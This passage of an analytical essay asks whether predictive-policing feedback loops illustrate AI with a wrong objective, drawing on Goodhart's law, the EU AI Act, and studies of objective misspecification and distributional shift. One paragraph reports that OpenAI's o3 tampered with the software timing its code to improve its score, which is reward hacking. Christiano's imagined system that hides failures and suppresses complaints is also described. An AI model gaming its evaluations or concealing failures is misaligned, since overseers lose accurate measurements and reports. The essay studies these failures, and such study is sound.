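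The German government also proposed in April 2026 to let police train AI models on personal data, according to a Bundestag document. Training on police files would create another way for the results of earlier searches to influence later ones.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in explicitly mentioning feedback loops. It regulates predictive policing mainly by banning some predictions about individuals and setting requirements for systems it classes as high-risk.

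Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits. The ban does not cover predictions that also rely on other information. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to a crime.

The ban also generally leaves out forecasts about places, such as PredPol's maps. Researchers have developed the feedback argument most fully for this kind of tool. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted a broader ban that would have covered some predictions based on location.

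Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must address any such "feedback loops" with suitable measures. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police data-analysis tools will usually count as high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses is mostly about assessing people and evidence, so a map based only on crime reports may fall outside this duty.

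The condition that a system must continue to learn can exclude systems that have feedback loops. In PredPol's formula, a new theft raises the score of the map box where it was recorded, even if nobody re-estimates the model's parameters. A company could therefore freeze its model and still have a feedback loop, because the model's predictions could affect the crime records used for later predictions.

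The Act would probably not apply at all to a points scheme with fixed weights, such as LASER, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as policing until December 2027 at the latest. Under either date, the duty is too recent to have produced much evidence about how police tools behave. Its existence also does not show that lawmakers had found a feedback loop in a police force. The Commission's first draft already mentioned feedback loops in April 2021, before the EU's rights agency published its simulations.

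### Lawsuits for police records

Researchers can learn more from public records suits than from rulings about searches or privacy, because the suits can uncover rules a department wrote for its own use. A manual that assigns points for police contact is strong evidence that contact could raise a score, since the department didn't write the rule with litigation in mind. The manual is weaker evidence that staff followed the rule. In Los Angeles, the inspector general found that staff in several areas ignored the points.

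The Brennan Center sued the New York police in 2016, and in 2017 a judge ordered the department to release records. The documents showed what data PredPol had requested for its New York trial. They helped establish what went into the forecasts, but not whether patrols later changed those data. In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, sued in 2018 for records on the department's data-driven programmes, including LASER.

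Chicago published an anonymised version of its Strategic Subject List in 2017, after journalists sought the data. The file contained a score for each of nearly 400,000 people, but only at one point in time. To test for feedback, researchers would need at least two sets of scores calculated with the same formula, and a record of what police did to each person in between.

The Pasco County sheriff's office withheld documents about its programme from CAIR Florida. A state appeals court ruled that this broke Florida's public records law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case. The court did not rule on the accuracy of the programme's list.

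Secrecy makes it hard to tell a weak feedback loop from one that nobody has been able to observe. PredPol's forecasts became public through a leak, not a lawsuit, and very few of the matching patrol logs came out. A court can order a department to release a log, but it can't recover dates that nobody wrote down, such as when police added people to the LASER list or removed them.

### City bans

Several American cities banned predictive policing without waiting for such evidence. Santa Cruz, whose police had helped develop PredPol, did so in June 2020, followed by New Orleans in December and Oakland in January 2021. Officials and campaigners mainly cited racial bias and the threat to civil liberties.

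Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing let the council approve a tool if it found that peer-reviewed research supported the technology and its data, and that the tool would protect people's rights and not perpetuate bias. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the software. The rule is a defensible way to decide what police may buy, but a city can adopt it without knowing whether its own forecasts ever created a feedback loop.

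## Whether this is a case of a wrong objective

Although a city council can ban crime forecasting without deciding what kind of failure it is preventing, anyone who cites predictive policing as a warning about AI has to decide whether the system failed because it pursued a stand-in for what people want. A lopsided patrol map can also come from bad sampling, from patrols that change crime, or from officers who change the figures.

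### The argument about proxies

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types, all of which involve optimising a proxy until its statistical relationship to the goal no longer holds.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens whenever the proxy is the goal plus some noise, because picking the highest scores also selects for upward noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. On a crime map, if chance and real differences contribute equally to the variation between boxes, a box with 10 more recorded crimes than average has a true excess of only about 5 on average.

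In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds what the gauge can measure. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. Someone who puts windmills wherever a model forecasts strong wind will eventually slow the wind and make the forecasts wrong. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In the usual story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant add that these effects matter more when the optimisation is more powerful, which is why they single out AI.

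Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving things out of an objective can be enough to cause harm. In their model, a person cares about $L$ features of the world and wants more of each, but a robot's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The features compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because as long as one is above its minimum, the robot can give up a little of it to gain a little of a feature in its objective.

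Their own example is a news feed with four features whose squares may add up to at most 100. A two-feature version works the same way. Let $s_1$ be crime prevention and $s_2$ fair treatment, with

$$U = s_1 + s_2, \qquad s_1^2 + s_2^2 \le 100$$

Suppose the city starts at $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 9.8$, so $U = 11.8$. A robot told only to raise $s_1$ increases $U$ at first, to 14.1 when both features reach 7.07. After that, the robot's own score continues to rise while $U$ falls. When $s_1$ reaches 10, there is no fair treatment left and $U$ is 10, lower than at the start.

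Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, that the person's welfare can fall arbitrarily low. The theorem requires that the objective stay fixed, that at least one feature it omits can fall very low, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They show that optimisation can be beneficial again if the person can keep revising the objective, or if the robot can avoid disturbing whatever the objective leaves out.

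Not every bad proxy does this much damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) lists pairs of easy and hard goals, including "Reducing reported crimes, vs. actually preventing crime." Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between the two because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for any that improve the measured result. Christiano imagines law enforcement reducing complaints and making people feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

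Christiano's imagined system resembles predictive policing less than it seems to. His system lowers reported crime, while the feared feedback loop raises recorded crime wherever police patrol. Software that minimised reported crime would do well by discouraging victims from calling the police. PredPol's formula estimates the crime figure and does not push it in either direction.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this theory by dropping the assumption that the error in a measure is independent of the goal. Experiments on AI systems have also advanced. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* examined language models optimised against a learned stand-in for a better measure of quality. Its results did not cover adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the stand-in, because the models of the time were too weak to do so. More recent models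 are capable of similar manipulation. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had tampered with the software that timed it, which researchers call reward hacking. The policing case is a weaker example of a wrong objective. Training by reward reinforces whatever raises the score, including cheating, whereas PredPol's nightly fitting does not try out different patrols and keep the ones that score best.

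### Forecasting the wrong quantity

The easiest interpretation to confirm is that PredPol has the wrong target. It forecasts recorded crime, which can change differently from actual crime. Between 2022 and 2023, police figures for rape and sexual assault fell from 0.45 to 0.40 per 1,000 people while the national victim survey's estimate rose from 0.40 to 0.78, according to the Presley Center (2026), a criminal justice research centre in California. The centre suggests that some incidents may not have reached police records. Some of the divergence is probably noise or a difference in definitions, because the survey's 2022 rate was lower than the police rate, which should not happen if both cover the same people and the survey picks up the crimes police know about.

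Unequal reporting also skews forecasts between neighbourhoods even without a feedback loop, as the Bogotá simulation showed. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* cites a survey in which 78% of white Americans, but only 54% of African Americans and 57% of Hispanic Americans, said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed. If people behave as they say, software trained on calls to the police would send too few officers to Black neighbourhoods. But Brantingham cites survey evidence that white Americans leave more crime unreported, which suggests the opposite bias. The findings may conflict because what people say they would do as witnesses differs from what they do as victims.

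Ordinary testing would not reveal either error. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the test data usually come from the same process as the training data. If police over-record crime in one district, a forecast that repeats the mistake scores well for doing so.

I would separate two problems here, though.

A victim survey in every district would measure crime better than police records do. But even a perfect crime map would omit how much crime a patrol prevents and how much it burdens residents. Only these omissions are errors in the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Both can occur without a feedback loop, so finding a loop is not evidence of either.

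### Learning only where police look

In the urn model, the forecast drifts even when officers record incidents truthfully. Weighting each discovered incident by the inverse of the probability that police visit its area removes the drift without changing the objective. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* connects this drift to the "ratchet effect" that Bernard Harcourt described in 2006. Police who search a higher-offending group more often will find it over-represented among their arrests, because "policing is like sampling". Ensign and colleagues identify the same problem in hiring software, which gets feedback only on the people a firm hired, and in tools that predict reoffending, which can be checked only against prisoners who were released.

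Everyone involved can want the right thing here and define it correctly. The department wants to know the crime rate in each area, and the software estimates that rate, but the estimate goes wrong because of where the data came from.

A defender of the wrong-objective reading could answer that reweighting does change the objective, since the software now minimises a different formula. This is strictly true, but by that standard almost any statistical mistake would count as a wrong objective. A pollster who phones only landlines and forgets to reweight the answers has a bad sample, but nobody would say the pollster had the wrong goal. The two problems also need different repairs, since a patrol log and some random visits would fix the urn, but no amount of crime data would fix a system instructed to maximise arrests.

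### Forecasts that change what they predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they later receive. They call this auto-induced distributional shift and do not assume that it is bad. A collision alarm is supposed to make its own predictions wrong by getting drivers to brake. A burglary forecast that leads a patrol to scare off the burglar is a similar case.

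Their main question is when training will push an algorithm towards causing such a shift. They call an incentive *present* if causing the shift would improve the algorithm's performance, and *hidden* if training does not lead the algorithm to act on it.

In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes less variable in the next round and easier to predict. A program could accept a worse score now to get better scores later. Ordinary training, which adjusts the program to reduce its current error, almost never produced this behaviour.

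Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of selection. They ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to make the sacrifice did better over time and spread, especially in large populations. In a simulated news service, the same selection made recommendations more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further.

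PredPol's nightly fitting resembles ordinary training. It chooses $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ to match the past year's records, which are already fixed when it runs. In the terms of performative prediction, refitting to the latest data does not reward steering future data, because no setting is scored on the records it will cause tomorrow. Drift can still happen as a side effect, but nothing in the training favours it.

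Training a program only for the present step does not guarantee that it won't learn to influence later ones. Krueger and colleagues found that one common learning method sometimes failed a related test with no outer layer, because the program's current action was correlated with its previous one and it credited the wrong action for the result. A police force or its software vendor could also add an outer layer, for example by running several versions of the software and keeping whichever had the most forecasts come true over six months. This would favour versions that send officers to find drug offences and discard versions whose patrols prevent the predicted burglaries.

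Jabri estimates that serious crime fell and shots-fired calls rose where police received a forecast, which suggests that both kinds of shift can occur in one department. Nothing in the software favored one kind over the other.

### Figures that officers change

The policing evidence for adversarial Goodhart comes mostly from CompStat, a management system that the New York police introduced in 1994 and many departments copied. Commanders answer for their precincts' crime figures at regular meetings. CompStat does not require forecasting software.

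Eckhouse, a political scientist, models the incentives this creates and shows that monitoring by numbers can lead even public-spirited officials to spend time on work that does not serve the public. Manipulation is hard to study because researchers see only the altered figures. Eckhouse therefore looks at rape reports, which police can reclassify as "unfounded", meaning that they conclude the rape did not happen. Police cannot do this with other violent crimes, so an excess of rape reports marked unfounded can be a sign of pressure to manipulate the figures.

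Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors, and the New York Police Department's own investigation later confirmed that police there had downgraded crime reports or failed to file them.

The evidence from Washington, D.C., is more ambiguous. After federal officials alleged manipulation, the city's inspector general reviewed police data from 2015 to 2025 and in July 2026 reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls (Fields 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The report did not indicate fraud or intent. It linked classification errors to the police department's 2013 decision to dissolve an independent unit that reviewed the figures. Careless classification would distort a forecast just as deliberate downgrading would, so bad figures alone do not prove gaming.

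Manipulating crime statistics under CompStat would usually counteract the feared feedback loop. A commander who records burglaries as lesser offenses lowers the precinct's forecast, so the software would send patrols elsewhere.

Incentives can also raise or lower the number of arrests. The Becker Friedman Institute summarises research by Prendergast on Los Angeles officers who responded to closer oversight with what he calls "drive and wave" policing. Arrest rates fell, then rose immediately when the department reversed the oversight in late 2002, and the overall rate had returned to its 1998 level by 2006. Officers had more reason to respond to burglaries and assaults, where a victim's call leaves a record, than to make narcotics arrests, which depend on an officer choosing to notice something. A forecast trained on drug arrests from those years would have tracked how willing officers were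 to look for drug crime.

In all of these cases, people did the optimising. The cases support Goodhart's law as a claim about institutions, and they match Christiano's example of reported crime much better than PredPol does.

### Two districts, three answers

An invented example shows how much the possible objectives can differ. Two districts, Ash and Birch, each have 1,000 crimes a month. The police department has 300 monthly patrol hours to divide between them, and currently gives 200 to Ash and 100 to Birch.

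Officers make one arrest for every 20 hours of patrol in either district. Victims report 30% of crimes in Ash and 60% in Birch. Crime in Ash is concentrated on a few streets, so patrols prevent more of it: $h$ hours of patrol prevent $\sqrt{h}$ crimes a month in Ash and $\tfrac12\sqrt{h}$ in Birch. Patrols prevent so few crimes that the other counts stay almost the same.

| The department divides hours by | Figures for Ash and Birch | Hours in Ash | Hours in Birch | Crimes prevented a month |
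|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 10 and 5 | 200 | 100 | 19.1 |
| Victims' reports | 300 and 600 | 100 | 200 | 17.1 |
| Crimes prevented by an extra hour | Equal at this split | 240 | 60 | 19.4 |
| True crime, if anyone knew it | 1,000 and 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 18.4 |

Allocating patrols to maximise arrests reproduces the old split between Ash and Birch, and would have reproduced any other split. Maximising reports favours Birch, where people trust the police enough to call. Maximising prevention favours Ash even more than maximising arrests does.

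Better data would correct the first two rules. Dividing arrests by patrol hours gives the same rate in both districts, and a victim survey would reveal the difference in reporting. Either correction would give each district 150 hours. The department still couldn't arrive at the split of 240 and 60, because it would know how much crime there is but not how much a patrol prevents. To learn that, it would have to vary the patrols, preferably at random, and measure crime independently.

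By luck, the arrest rule comes within a quarter of a crime of the lowest possible total, so a department that judged it only by total crime would have little reason to question it. But the allocation with the least crime is not obviously the best one. It gives Ash four times as many patrol hours as Birch, and it prevents one more crime a month across both districts than an even split would. Some residents of Ash would think that too small a benefit to justify the extra patrols.

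### Why the loops might count as support

Convenience shaped the choice of proxy, which broadly fits the general argument. Passi and Barocas observed the process during six months of fieldwork at a company whose subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people looking for loans. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff took that to mean the chance that a particular dealer would lend, but few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team used credit scores instead. Because the scores came in inconsistent ranges, the team settled on whether a score was above 500.

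Each step was reasonable, and the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of any of them. When the project stalled, a business analyst said it had failed because it was difficult to separate people on either side of 500. The team was no longer asking its original question about what dealers wanted. LASER's point for each police contact could easily have arisen in a similar way, since a department can count contact cards but not dangerousness.

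The harm was also hard to see from the data. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's score keeps improving while the person's welfare falls. A policing forecast can likewise score well for the wrong reasons, as Chicago's list may have done.

Finally, institutions relied on some of these scores more than was justified. Chicago police used a prediction of who would be killed to look for shooters. In Pasco County, deputies kept visiting a woman who had gone nine months without an arrest. This point offers weaker support than the other two, because other departments, such as Plainfield's, ignored the software almost completely.

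### Why they might not

The systems did very little optimising. Manheim and Garrabrant tie the severity of Goodhart effects to the power of the optimisation, which suggests that a more powerful method aimed at the same records should do more harm. The evidence does not show that pattern. In Bogotá, a simple moving average went wrong in much the same way as the aftershock model. In Baltimore, inequality between neighbourhoods grew faster under PredPol than under the one-year map, but PredPol's heavier weighting of recent crimes could explain that. LASER had no optimiser. Lum writes in HRDAG's FAQs that any reasonable model trained on the Oakland data would have made very similar predictions.

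The feedback loop also depended on people, who decided whether to follow the map, whom to stop and what to write down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares real accidents with the categories AI safety researchers use, and concludes that such accidents are seldom caused by the technology alone. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at a phone. The software did not identify the pedestrian, but investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture", because managers were able to review operators' behaviour and rarely did.

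They still consider real cases useful evidence, and want safety research to start from them and to include mistakes in engineering, oversight and consultation as well as flaws in the stated objective. Dobbe (2025) later took up the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report. On this view, predictive policing illustrates safety failures well but is a poor example of a misspecified reward.

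If the system is the whole department, software and officers together, then it was arguably pursuing a proxy. That fairly describes CompStat and Pasco's quotas for home checks. Christiano too expects machine learning to amplify existing institutional habits. But this is then evidence about institutions, and people applied Goodhart's law to institutions long before they applied it to AI. We can learn little from it about what a powerful search would do with the same proxy.

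The last difficulty is that "wrong objective" implies a right one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single person with a single measure of welfare, but a city has burglary victims, people tired of being stopped, and many who are both. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that even unbiased and effective forecasts can be unfair if they burden innocent members of some groups for the sake of greater security overall. Defenders of such policies answer that the heavily policed neighbourhoods also gain the most from lower crime. The paper responds that people are entitled to refuse a risky benefit, so the gain counts in favour of the policy only if the community has accepted it.

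That response gives residents a say, but it does not settle what to do when they disagree. Some people in Ash would want all 240 hours. Mohler and colleagues faced a version of this problem in Indianapolis, where they had to choose a number, $\chi$, for how much accuracy to give up for more equal patrols. Complete records of every crime in the city would not have determined what $\chi$ should be.
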